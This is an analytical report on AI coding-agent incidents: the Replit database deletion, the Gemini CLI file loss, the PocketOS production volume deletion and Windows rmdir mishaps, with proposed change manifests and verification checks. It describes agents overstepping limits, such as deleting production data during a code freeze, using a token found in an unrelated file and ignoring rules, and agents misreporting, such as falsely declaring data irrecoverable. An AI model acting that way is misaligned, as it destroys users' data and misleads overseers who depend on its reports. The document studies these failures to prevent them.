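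Reports agree that the data was restored but differ on who restored it. Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune says that he recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. A Fast Company article, quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. SFist reports that Replit confirmed the restoration and called the agent's claim a "hallucination".

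In his statement of 20 July, which LatestLY quotes, Masad attributed the error to the agent's lack of documentation. He wrote that it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs" and that Replit would force it to search the company's documentation. SaaStr repeats this explanation but may simply have taken it from Masad. The explanation is plausible for the claim about the feature, because an agent that had no description of Replit's rollback could easily assume that it works like ordinary version control, which restores code but not databases.

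Missing documentation is a weaker explanation for the claim that all versions were destroyed. That claim concerned what Replit's systems held that evening, which the agent could not have learned from a manual. Missing documentation was also a reason to say "I don't know", but the agent said "impossible". The word "internal" is a little odd too, because the answer was in a public quick-start guide.

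The false claim also doesn't fit well with the idea of a cover-up, because it made the agent's mistake look worse than it was. An agent trying to escape blame would have done better to point out that a rollback could reverse the deletion with one click. The error is what one would expect from an agent guessing during an angry conversation about a catastrophe, although an agent's account of itself can't establish its motive.

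The Stack puts much of the blame on Lemkin for believing the agent instead of reading the manual, and doubts that a quickly built test project should be called "production". The point about the manual is partly fair, since one page would have told him whether the deletion could be undone. But The Register notes that Replit promoted its service with the story of an operations manager with "0 coding skills". Someone like that will ask the agent first, and may not know that checkpoints exist. According to SaaStr, the agent's answer nearly convinced Lemkin's team that the data was permanently lost.

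A false claim that data is gone is harmful because it stops people from looking for a way to recover it. The user may start rebuilding the data by hand, or keep working in the empty database, so that a later rollback would erase the new work. The user may also wait until the last good backup expires, after which the data really can't be recovered. The opposite error, promising a backup that doesn't exist, does harm earlier by making someone careless about approving a deletion.

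Checking whether a change can be undone is usually easy, because one can look up the list of restore points. Trying a restore takes a bit more effort. According to the quick-start guide, a rollback discarded everything after the checkpoint, including the "AI conversation context". The repair could therefore remove the record of what the agent had said, though Lemkin's screenshots preserved some of it.

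Published accounts repeated the false claim after the rollback had worked. Five days later, on 23 July, Athrappully wrote that Lemkin had "no ability to roll back the changes", though a few paragraphs later the same article quotes Masad on the one-click restore. The OECD entry cites "permanent data loss" as one reason for its classification of the incident.

### What Replit promised and what it delivered

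Masad said Replit had worked on the fixes over the weekend and was already rolling some out. Replit's documentation from 2026 shows what became of several of them.

| Promise | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Separate development and production databases | Delivered |
| A planning or chat-only mode | A Plan Mode exists |
| Forced search of Replit's documentation | SaaStr says that the agent now has this access, but gives no test of it |
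| One-click restore of the whole project | Masad described this as already available |
| A staging environment, for rehearsing a release | Unclear |
| A refund and a postmortem | Unclear |

The separation of databases matters most. Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. This is a real barrier, unlike an instruction in `replit.md`, and it would have prevented the deletion as Masad described it. A narrower risk remains because the agent can still add and delete tables and columns in the development database, and Replit applies those structural changes to production when the user publishes. If the agent deleted a column in development and the user published without noticing, live data could still be lost.

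Replit's documentation index lists a Plan Mode, which partly meets the need for a code freeze. A user can presumably discuss a project there without risk to the code. In a post that is mostly grateful to Replit, SaaStr doubts that a planning mode amounts to a true code freeze. A user who leaves the mode to get work done must again rely on instructions to the agent.

SaaStr also credits the new release with checkpoints that capture the conversation and the state of the database. The guide that The Stack quoted already described both, so at least part of this improvement seems to have existed before the incident. Lemkin lacked correct information about the feature on 17 July. Replit has since published *Data recovery*, a page on how to restore either database.

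The forced search is the fix that addresses the false recovery claim, and it has the least evidence behind it. SaaStr writes that the agent would now "presumably" describe recovery options accurately. A simple test would be to delete a table in a scratch project and ask the agent whether the table can be restored. A correct answer would show only that the agent can find the right page, not that it checks which checkpoints a particular project has.

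### How long the loss went unnoticed

The posts don't give the time of the deletion, so any estimate of how long Lemkin took to discover it is rough. In his Day 9 post, he wrote that the core pages were rewritten and the database deleted the day before. If the database still worked during that day's session, as the agent's message implies, he learned of the loss within a day and probably within hours.

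Lemkin may have noticed the deletion almost immediately. 80 Level quotes the agent recalling that he "immediately" said "No" and "Stop" and complained that it hadn't asked, which sounds as if he was watching the command run. That is hard to reconcile with his discovering the loss when he came back, unless the rows were already gone and he was objecting to a later command. The empty database in the confession presents the same puzzle, and the missing log would probably resolve both. The available evidence only places the delay between a few minutes and a day.

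The agent's false claim that the deletion could not be undone went undetected until Lemkin tested it and the rollback worked. 80 Level puts the rollback on the next day, so this detection delay was also about a day at most.

### The manifest that Lemkin didn't have

In the manifest below, I assume that the push caused the deletion. The row counts come from the agent's confession, and SaaStr repeated them after the recovery. The plus sign on the second figure suggests that nobody had an exact count of the companies. I left out the exit code because the quoted screenshots don't show it. Every line concerns the production database, which was also the development database.

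| Line | Moment | Object | Operation | Before | After | Restore point | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Before the command | Both tables | Push of table definitions (planned) | 1,206 executives, 1,196+ companies | No change expected | Latest checkpoint | Drizzle's comparison and a row count |
| 2 | Seconds after | Executives | Delete (done) | 1,206 | 0 | Latest checkpoint | Row count |
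| 3 | Seconds after | Companies | Delete (done) | 1,196+ | 0 | Latest checkpoint | Row count |
| 4 | Seconds after | Latest checkpoint | None | Includes the database | Still available | Not applicable | Replit's list of checkpoints |

Line 1 is the only one that could have prevented the deletion, and it might easily have failed. Its forecast comes from Drizzle, which had apparently reported "No changes detected", so a user who read only the forecast would have had no reason to object. The useful part is the environment, because during a freeze any command that writes to production is a reason to stop, whatever its forecast. Lemkin had in effect already asked for this line with his rule about showing all proposed changes, and the agent ignored the rule. The platform would therefore have had to produce the entry and hold the command until he answered, since merely logging the entry while he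 was away would not have stopped the deletion. Given how he reacted, he would almost certainly have rejected the command.

The "before" column of line 1 would also have helped the investigation. A value of 1,206 would have made the push the most likely cause, while zero would have meant that the rows were already gone and the agent had identified the wrong command as the cause.

Lines 2 and 3 come too late to save the rows, but a program can interpret them without any judgement. It can detect that two tables have gone from about 1,200 rows each to none and message the user within seconds. Lemkin would then have learned of the loss from the count instead of a failed batch job, possibly hours sooner. Less new work would have piled up after the last good checkpoint, so a rollback would have discarded less. A timed entry naming the operation would also have made the agent's vague "something happened"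 much harder to sustain.

The row counts could not have disproved the claim that the data was gone for good, because an empty table looks the same whether or not a checkpoint exists. If anything, a drop to zero makes "destroyed all database versions" sound more believable. Lemkin already knew the database was empty when he wrote that he would never trust Replit again, and exact row counts wouldn't have changed his mind.

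Line 4 contradicts the agent if Replit's own systems fill it in, but the agent would probably have written "none". The entry should list the time of the checkpoint and whether it includes the database, since a checkpoint of the code alone would not have helped here.

If Lemkin had seen that line, he could have started the rollback on Thursday evening. He got his data back the next day anyway, so it would have saved him some hours and a good deal of distress. It would have done far more for a user who believed the agent and never tried the rollback. That user could recover the data only until the last checkpoint containing it expired, and he could not learn of that deadline from the row counts.

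## The Gemini CLI file loss and its disputed cause

A few days after the Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI to reorganise a folder on his Windows computer. At the end, the agent told him it had lost his data. Gupta published an account of how the agent had destroyed the files, and news sites repeated it. According to a commenter who quoted his reply, Gupta later wrote that he had found the files in the top level of drive C. If he did, the agent had moved the files to the wrong place and then wrongly declared them lost.

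Gupta, who works at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which excerpts a Mashable article, quotes him as a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding" and says he is not a developer, but LatestLY's *Gemini AI Blunder* calls him a software developer. The reconstruction below relies mainly on comments by programmers in the Hacker News discussion on frontpage, who quoted many of the commands from his session.

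### The session, command by command

Gupta was running the agent in a folder called `claude-code-experiments`. He asked it to rename that folder "AI CLI experiments" and to move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project". He didn't say where the second folder should be. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes it as a subfolder, but the agent's commands placed it one level up, which should have meant the desktop. The session then went as follows:

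1. The agent found that it couldn't rename the folder it was running in and announced a different approach.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The command `mkdir` creates a folder, and the two dots stand for the folder one level up. The agent took the command as successful.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder. When it then listed that folder, the files had gone but the subfolders were still there.
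4. It moved the subfolders separately. A commenter called clippyplz explained that the asterisk covers files but not folders, which the agent apparently hadn't expected.
5. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it. He asked the agent to reverse its changes, and it searched for the files several times without success.
6. The agent told him that it had "failed you completely and catastrophically" and that the loss was irreversible.

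After the wildcard move, the agent checked its work by listing the source folder. The listing could show which files had left, but not whether they had arrived. The agent then sent the subfolders to the same destination.

Some claims in the agent's last message were better supported than others. The agent was only guessing that `mkdir` had failed. It also wrote that its moves had sent the files to "an unknown location", which accurately described what it knew. A few lines later it wrote "I have lost your data", but nothing in the session supports that. The agent knew only that the files weren't in the places it had searched.

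The agent blamed its failed search on security constraints that kept it inside the project folder, which was by then empty. This explanation is also doubtful, because the agent's own `move` command had just sent files out of the project, and clippyplz remarked on its willingness to work around its tools. It is unclear whether the tool would have let the agent search the whole drive, but the agent could have told Gupta to search it himself.

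### Gupta's explanation

According to Gupta's analysis, `mkdir` failed, so the folder never existed, but the agent assumed it did and carried on. When someone moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, according to the analysis, Windows renames the file to the name of the missing folder. The wildcard command therefore renamed each file in turn to `anuraag_xyz project`, and each one overwrote the one before it until only the last file was left.

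This process destroys all but one of the files in a folder. The explanation is worrying because no single step is a deletion, so a safeguard that looks for delete commands would not detect the loss.

In a passage quoted on frontpage, Gupta said he had "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and had used AI to help analyse the incident and write his account. He asked experts whether it was accurate. The news reports mostly omitted these caveats. WinBuzzer presents the overwriting as fact and says the agent "permanently deleted" everything but the last file. Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, which excerpts an Ars Technica article, also says the moves destroyed the data.

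The part about a single file is correct. Several commenters confirmed that moving one file to a name that doesn't exist renames it, on both Linux and Windows, because the same command moves and renames files. They disputed that the same applies to moving many files.

### What Windows does with several files

The commenter layer8 wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a destination that doesn't exist, and gives the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another commenter, Ukv, quoted the same message. But llm_nerd said that Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it, and that anyone could easily verify this.

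These reports contradict each other. The reports that the move fails have somewhat better support, since two people gave the wording of the error and llm_nerd showed no output. The commenters may have been using different shells. llm_nerd noted in another comment that `move` behaves differently in the older Windows command prompt and the newer PowerShell. But neither behavior destroys a file, because all the files stay where they are if the move fails and all end up in the new folder if Windows creates it.

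The agent's listing showed that the files had left the project folder. If Windows refuses to move several files to a missing folder, the destination folder must have existed somewhere, so `mkdir` must have worked.

Gupta's analysis cited Microsoft's documentation of the `move` command to support its account of the renaming. Two commenters, magicalist and gerdesj, read the linked page and reported that it didn't describe this behaviour. The analysis also said that the renamed file would appear in the current folder, but the two dots in the command refer to the folder above. Another commenter tested the command in a terminal and attributed the mistake to a typo.

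Overwriting should also have triggered a warning. By default, `move` prompts for confirmation before it replaces an existing file, and the commenter fireattack posted an example. The prompt doesn't appear when `move` runs from a batch file (a saved list of commands), and layer8 suggested that the agent might have been issuing its commands that way. In that case, `move` could have overwritten files without a warning, as Gupta's explanation requires, but layer8 still thought the explanation was wrong about the wildcard.

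Overwriting would have left one file, called `anuraag_xyz project`, on the desktop. The most direct objection is that, according to clippyplz, the command output in the session showed no such file. He called this "the smoking gun". Both WinBuzzer and the Mashable article excerpted by Slashdot say that the last file survived, but they are repeating a prediction from the analysis.

The subfolders are hard to explain as well. After the wildcard move, a file would have had the name that the agent was using for a folder. By llm_nerd's account, moves to that name would then have failed, so the subfolders should have stayed in the project. The only evidence that the project folder was empty is the agent's own report, but that report fits badly with the overwriting explanation.

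The explanation could still hold in one case. A commenter called HocusLocus pointed out that an agent's software might expand the asterisk itself and issue a separate command for each file, and single-file moves can overwrite one another. This would still require a failed `mkdir`, no confirmation prompts and a leftover file that nobody could find, all at once.

### Paths outside the project

Other commenters suspected that the cause was how Gemini CLI handles locations outside the project folder. One, gwynforthewyn, wondered whether `mkdir` had failed because the tool was not allowed to access the parent folder. He also doubted the analysis's suggestion that `mkdir`'s many error codes had confused the agent, since a program normally only needs to check whether the exit code is zero. Ukv objected that the tool had apparently been allowed to move files to the same place, so it would be odd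 if it were not allowed to create a folder there.

The commenter daxfohl suggested a worse possibility, that the tool had noticed the destination was outside the project and deleted the files instead of moving them. He soon backed away from this, saying he couldn't imagine how a move would turn into a deletion, and advised looking further, "Maybe root folder".

Ukv's own guess was that `mkdir` had created the folder in an unexpected place. The tool might have been accessing the project through a link stored elsewhere on the disk. The asterisk would then still match the project's files, but "one level up" would mean the folder that held the link.

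### The files in the root of drive C

In a reply on his own bug report, quoted in the last comment of the discussion on frontpage, Gupta wrote, "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search," and apologised for raising the alarm. He said the agent's responses and the later "analysis" by Gemini and Claude had sent him "down a bad rabbit hole". He still thought the bug was valid from a user's point of view, though not nearly as severe.

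This quotation is second-hand, from a commenter who was impatient with Gupta, but it is credible. The comment links to the reply, the quoted text includes the name of the person who prompted the search, and Gupta had no reason to invent a discovery that undermined his account. The discovery also explains both the missing folder and the missing leftover file.

The reply contains no explanation of how the files got there, and the cause remains unresolved. Ukv's guess fits only if the tool was working from a folder directly below the root, where going up one level leads to `C:\`. Ukv's example was a link deep inside the program's own folder, which would have put the files somewhere else. A quoting fault is also possible. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a misplaced quotation mark sent another tool's command to the same root, but nobody in the discussion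 proposed this for Gupta's files. Google didn't answer Mashable's request for comment before the article appeared.

Gupta seems to have been misinformed twice. The agent told him that his data was gone. He then asked Gemini and Claude what had happened, and they helped him explain a loss that had not occurred. The explanation was detailed enough to persuade journalists, and its technical language probably made it harder for him to suspect that the files were still on the disk. Searching the whole drive for one file name he remembered would have tested whether the files were gone before anyone tried to explain why.

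The entries in the incident collections do not include the correction and still describe what people believed in the first days after the session. The AI Incident Database entry says that the agent permanently deleted the files, although it attributes this to Gupta's report. The OECD entry classifies the case as an incident because of "irreversible data loss."

### The same session with three files

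A small invented example shows which records would have settled the dispute. A folder called `work` sits on the desktop and contains `notes.txt`, `plan.txt` and `test.py`. There is nothing called `new` on the desktop or in the root of drive C. An agent working in `work` runs two commands:

- `mkdir "..\new"`
- `move * "..\new"`

Before the first command, the listings are the same under every explanation. After `mkdir`, `work` still contains all three files. The table gives the other listings, which use full paths so that "desktop" always means the actual desktop.

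| Explanation | Desktop after `mkdir` | `work` after `move` | Desktop after `move` | Root of C after `move` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `mkdir` failed and the files overwrote one another | No `new` | Empty | One file, `new`, with the contents of `test.py` | No `new` |
| `mkdir` failed and Windows refused the move | No `new` | All three files | No `new` | No `new` |
| `mkdir` failed and `move` created the folder | No `new` | Empty | A folder, `new`, with all three files | No `new` |
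| `mkdir` created the folder in the root of C | No `new` | Empty | No `new` | A folder, `new`, with all three files |
| The tool blocked `mkdir` and deleted the files | No `new` | Empty | No `new` | No `new` |

The overwriting row assumes that Windows handles the files in alphabetical order, so `test.py` comes last. The row for the root of C assumes that the files arrived in a folder, which Gupta's reply leaves unclear.

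Listings of `work` and the desktop are enough to identify any of the first three explanations. If Windows refused the move, the files are still in `work`. If it overwrote them, the desktop holds one file where there should be a folder. If it created the folder, all three files are inside it. Under either of the last two explanations, the files are in neither place, and only a search of the rest of the drive can show whether they are safe or gone.

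Gupta's session matches those last two rows. The files had left the project, he found no folder on the desktop, and the output reportedly contained no leftover file. This should have prompted a wider search. What he later found in the root of C narrows the match to the fourth row, but it doesn't explain how the path went wrong.

After its wildcard move, the agent listed only the source folder, `work`. That folder would be empty whether the files had been moved correctly, overwritten, misplaced or deleted, so the third column alone would not have helped much.

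### The check that should have followed `mkdir`

Under every explanation in the table, the desktop has no folder called `new` after `mkdir`, and all three files are still in `work` (second column). If the agent had looked for the folder then, it would have found the problem before moving anything. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta's analysis faulted the agent for never making this read-after-write check. That criticism is right, even though the analysis was probably wrong about what happened to the files.

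In the three-file example, the full check has these steps:

1. Before running `mkdir`, work out the full path of the new folder, such as `C:\Users\Ana\Desktop\new`, and write it down.
2. Run the command and read its exit code.
3. Look up the full path and confirm that it exists and is a folder.
4. If it is missing, stop and tell the user before running `move`.
5. After the move, list both folders and confirm that the three names missing from `work` are now in `new`, with the same sizes as before.

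Checking the exit code can't replace looking up the folder. If `mkdir` had failed in the ordinary way, a nonzero code would have been enough to stop the agent. But if it created the folder in the root of C, it would have succeeded and returned zero, even though the folder wasn't where the agent intended.

The full path matters for the same reason. If the agent checks with `dir "..\new"`, which lists the folder's contents, the fault that misdirected `mkdir` could misdirect `dir` too. In that case the agent would see an empty new folder, as expected, move the files, and see all three when it listed the folder again. Every check would pass even though the files were in the wrong place. A lookup by full path, or a look at the desktop in the file manager, doesn't depend on how the tool interprets `..`.

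Gupta made this kind of independent check when he looked at his desktop, but only after the files had moved. If the agent had paused after `mkdir` and asked him whether he could see the new folder, he could have answered in a few seconds, and a program could have checked much faster.

Checking before `mkdir` that the folder does not already exist guards against mixing the files with older ones, but it does not confirm that `mkdir` created the folder in the right place.

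A safer command would also have helped, depending on the cause. A Slashdot reader recommended ending the destination with a backslash, as in `move notes.txt "..\new\"`, so that Windows treats it as a folder and returns an error if the folder doesn't exist. On Hacker News, fireattack posted the resulting error. The backslash would prevent overwriting because Windows could no longer interpret the destination as a new name for the file. It would not help if the folder had been created in the wrong place, because the folder would still exist and Windows would return no error.

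Moving one file first is a more general precaution. If the folder is missing, Windows renames `notes.txt` to `new`, and its contents survive because there is nothing yet to overwrite. The agent can then see on the desktop that `new` is a file, not a folder, and rename it back. If the folder is in the root of C, one file ends up in the wrong place and the other two stay in `work`. A file would be destroyed only if the tool really deleted files, and the loss would then be one file out of three.

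It would be safer still for the agent to copy the files, compare the copies with the originals, and delete the originals only if everything matched. That takes more time and disk space, which hardly matters for a folder of small experiments. Even the deleting tool that daxfohl imagined would presumably not have removed the originals after a copy.

### A manifest for Gupta's session

A manifest of the real session would have needed only a few lines, all about Gupta's own computer. The table uses "all" and "none" because none of the reports gives the number of files. It lists the restore point as "none known", though Gupta would have had one if he had switched on Gemini CLI's optional checkpoints. The exit codes would have to come from the session.

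| Line | Moment | Object | Operation | Before | After | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Before `mkdir` | `anuraag_xyz project` on the desktop | Create (planned) | Absent | Folder expected | Full path worked out from the command |
| 2 | After `mkdir` | The same folder | Create (not confirmed) | Absent | Absent | Desktop listing |
| 3 | After the wildcard move | Files in `claude-code-experiments` | Move out (done) | All | None | Project listing |
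| 4 | After the wildcard move | `anuraag_xyz project` on the desktop | Move in (not confirmed) | Absent | Absent | Desktop listing |
| 5 | After the wildcard move | The same files in the root of C | Move in (done) | None | All | Record of file changes on the whole drive |

Gupta probably would not have objected to line 1, since he looked for the folder on his desktop and so seems to have been content with that location. The line is useful mainly because it specifies what line 2 has to match. It would also have shown that the agent was about to work outside its project folder. A commenter called pmxi said users should only ask such tools to change files inside the project, and blamed Gupta's request for crossing that boundary. But the request didn't require the agent to cross it, because the agent could have created the new folder inside the project, where it could have found the files again.

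Only line 2 could have changed the outcome. It was available as soon as `mkdir` returned, while every file was still in its original folder. If `mkdir` had failed, acting on this line would have prevented any loss, and if it had created a folder in the root of C, only an empty folder would have needed cleaning up. As in the Replit case, though, logging the line would not have been enough without something to block the next command.

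The last point at which someone could have prevented the loss of the files depends on which explanation is correct. If the moves overwrote one another, the first file was lost when the second was moved, probably a fraction of a second into the wildcard command. That was too fast for anyone to intervene, so the command had to be stopped before it started. If the files went to the root of the C drive, they were recoverable as long as nobody deleted them, and Gupta found them there after publishing his analysis.

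Lines 3 and 4 come after the wildcard move, but together they would have corrected the agent's account by showing that the files had left one folder and hadn't arrived in the other. That isn't evidence of deletion, but it would have given the agent a reason to stop before it moved the subfolders as well.

Line 5 would have contradicted the claim that the data was lost, but it is the hardest line to produce, because a manifest limited to the project and the intended destination would not include the root of the drive. A tool would have to record changes across the whole disk and separate the moved files from everything else Windows was writing at the time. It would be simpler to search the drive for one of the missing filenames whenever line 4 doesn't match line 3. With either method, Gupta could have found his files within minutes, before he asked two more models to explain the loss.

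## Deletions that reached further than the agent believed

Anuraag Gupta's agent was wrong about where his files had gone. Other agents have been wrong about what their commands would delete. At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted the object it named but misunderstood what that object was. Agents on several Windows computers ran commands that deleted far more than the folder they had correctly named.

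### One request at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Crane posted on X on 25 April 2026, dates the deletion to the previous afternoon. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found a mismatched credential (a password or key). It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. In a file unrelated to the task, it found the API token it needed to send commands to another system. Crane had created that token to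 add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway deleted the live database along with its backups.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He reproduces the same request and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the volume belonged to production, so the central facts don't depend on what the agent reported.

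When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only". The deletion was not limited to staging, but it is harder to establish that the agent believed it would be. An explanation written after the event is weak evidence, and Crane published nothing the agent had written before the deletion. Still, the explanation fits the other facts, because the task was in staging and nobody had asked for a deletion.

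It is also unclear how the agent came to use a production volume's identifier. The agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether the identifier was "shared across environments", which suggests that staging and production used the same volume. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether they did, or whether they had separate volumes and the agent picked the wrong one.

A command log would have been little help before the deletion, because the request identified the volume only by an ID starting with `3d2c42fb`, with no name or mention of production. Anyone reading the request in advance would have had to look up the ID, which the agent didn't do. The ID is enough to prove afterwards which volume the agent deleted.

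### Nine seconds and thirty hours

The well-known nine-second figure for the deletion comes from Crane, who doesn't say exactly what he timed. Abdelwahab gives no duration. Even if the deletion took twice as long, nobody could realistically have noticed and stopped it.

The other figure, 30 hours, changed meaning as people repeated it. In Crane's post, it is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* both describe a 30-hour outage. But by the time Crane finished the post, he had restored a three-month-old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The complete outage was therefore probably shorter than 30 hours. The disruption lasted longer because,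 according to Computing, PocketOS worked from the old backup until Railway recovered the data, which took two days.

Because of the gaps, rental companies had no record of the people who came to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories held by Stripe, a payment company. Some of his newest customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe still had their records and kept billing them.

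### What Railway could still recover

In its explanation, the agent called deleting a database volume the most "irreversible action possible". Crane had good reason to fear that the data was permanently lost, because the newest backup he could recover was three months old and Railway's documentation, as he quotes it, states that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data.

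Abdelwahab explained the recovery on Tuesday 28 April. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups. The agent's request had also set off a chain of deletions that made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. The agent was therefore wrong about recovery too, but its error was more understandable than the Replit agent's, which contradicted a public guide. In the PocketOS case, both the documentation and the screen indicated a permanent loss.

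It is less certain how complete the recovery was. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was recovered "apparently in full". Neither gives the time of the last recovered booking or explains what happened to bookings that customers entered in the old backup over the weekend.

Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told Leib that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Most of the two days was therefore spent trying to reach someone who could act. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Chandler (2026) reports a Railway marketer's account that a support engineer had thought somebody was already handling the ticket.

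Some reports still described the data as permanently lost after it had been recovered. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* treats the three missing months as permanently lost. Chandler's article of 4 May says the database was restored from the three-month-old backup, even though it also quotes Railway saying it had restored the data. The OECD's generated summary lists "significant data loss" and omits the recovery, which the human-edited entry in the AI Incident Database includes.

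Antipov (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data (*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

### Crane, Railway and Cursor on responsibility

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse, because they came from the design of its platform and affected every customer with live data there. He left the model's own responsibility for a later post.

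Critics on X said Crane had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*. That is accurate, but an agent that can read a file can use any key in it. His better defence is that he didn't know how much the key allowed. He says Railway gave no warning when he created it.

Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that had received a token with full permissions and called an old endpoint (an address where a system accepts requests). Abdelwahab conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required, and that Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours while its API carried them out immediately. sungkhum raised the problem on Railway's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and a reply, apparently from staff, also said that the API deleted without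 the delay.

The two sides disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and says project tokens can be limited to one environment. If that's right, a staging token should have prevented the deletion, provided production had its own volume. But none of the three types can be restricted to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, the only one Crane needed. Railway offers finer permissions through a separate system for outside apps.

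Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and Leib had asked both for comment. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop tool calls that might destroy production environments. He also emphasizes the agent's admission that it broke its rules, but the main rule it quoted prohibits destructive "git commands". Git is a program for managing versions of code, and deleting a volume through Railway's API isn't a git command. Chandler's summary leaves out the word "git", which makes the breach look clearer than it was. The agent still acted against the spirit of the rule, and if its explanation is accurate, it also broke a separate instruction never to guess.

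### The entry that had to come before the request

A short manifest would have exposed the error, but Railway would have had to supply all of it, because the agent didn't know what the volume was and Crane didn't know about the offsite copy.

| Line | Moment | Object | Operation | Environment | Before | After | Restore point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Before the request | Volume `3d2c42fb-…` | Delete (planned) | Production | Live database and its backups | None expected | Offsite copy |
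| 2 | Seconds after | The same volume | Delete (done) | Production | Present | Absent | Offsite copy |
| 3 | Seconds after | Backups of the volume | Delete (done) | Production | Available | Shown as unavailable | Offsite copy |

Only line 1 could have prevented the deletion. The word "production" directly contradicts the agent's belief, and Crane would surely have refused, since he hadn't asked the agent to delete anything. Abdelwahab remarks that people know production and staging are different "even when the API treats them the same", which means nothing in Railway's response would have corrected the agent. As in the Replit case, the platform would have had to hold the request to give Crane time to answer.

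Crane similarly wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message or a person typing the volume's name. Typing the name would help only if he knew which volume it referred to. Copying out `3d2c42fb-…` would have shown him no more than the original request did.

A person also has to see the planned entry. Chandler describes an incident from March in which a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The founder of DataTalks.Club, Alexey Grigorev, was using Terraform, a tool that can print a plan of what it will create, change or destroy before it does anything. Grigorev wrote that he had treated the plan and the commands that carry it out as something he could delegate to the agent, and concluded that this had removed the last layer of safety.

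Line 2 would have saved Crane little time, because he had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. Line 3 would have helped more if the restore point had come from Railway's internal records. Crane would then have known on Friday that an offsite copy existed, and he could have pressed Railway to restore it instead of rebuilding bookings by hand. A manifest based only on what customers could see would have repeated the mistake and listed no recent backup.

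Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. A deletion can therefore be stopped up to two days after the request, instead of only before it. Under the new rules, Crane could have reversed the deletion himself on Friday afternoon, and a prompt alert like line 2 would have been useful.

### A temporary folder on drive D

The PocketOS request identified the volume that Railway deleted, but users on Windows have reported agents running commands that included the correct folder path but deleted something else. These reports vary a lot in detail.

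- On 15 June 2026, a Cursor agent moved a user's project to another drive and then tried to delete the empty folder left on the desktop. The user says that the command wiped about 200 GB from drive C and forced a reinstallation of Windows (*Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*).
- On 28 July, a Cursor agent tried to delete a temporary folder on drive D. The user reported about 210,000 deletions in *[Windows] Agent Shell*.
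- A third Cursor user lost games and other files on drive D when the agent tried to delete one add-on folder. The post, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, doesn't include the exact command.
- A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found a project folder almost empty after the agent tried to delete a small test folder inside it. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* describes the case.

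The July report has the most useful records. The agent had converted a spreadsheet and wanted to delete the temporary folder it had used. The user posted these details:

| Record | Entry | What it suggests on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | Delete one temporary folder | A small cleanup |
| Elapsed time | 40.8 seconds | A much larger job |
| Exit code | 32 | Another program was using a file |
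| Check after the command | The temporary folder still exists | The cleanup failed |
| Error text | Paths such as `\System Volume Information` | The command had left the folder |
| Windows change journal | About 210,201 deletions | A huge loss of files |

According to the user, the agent saw the exit code and the surviving folder and concluded that the cleanup had failed. This is the opposite of falsely reporting success. The agent read both signs correctly, but it had checked only the folder it meant to delete. That folder survived because the command was running from inside it, and Windows doesn't remove a folder that a program is working in.

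The error text was also easy to misread. The agent had used a quiet option that printed only failures, so the long list of paths showed files that had survived. An agent that reads such a list as an ordinary record of failed deletions will conclude that very little happened. The agent should have been worried that the list included files outside the temporary folder.

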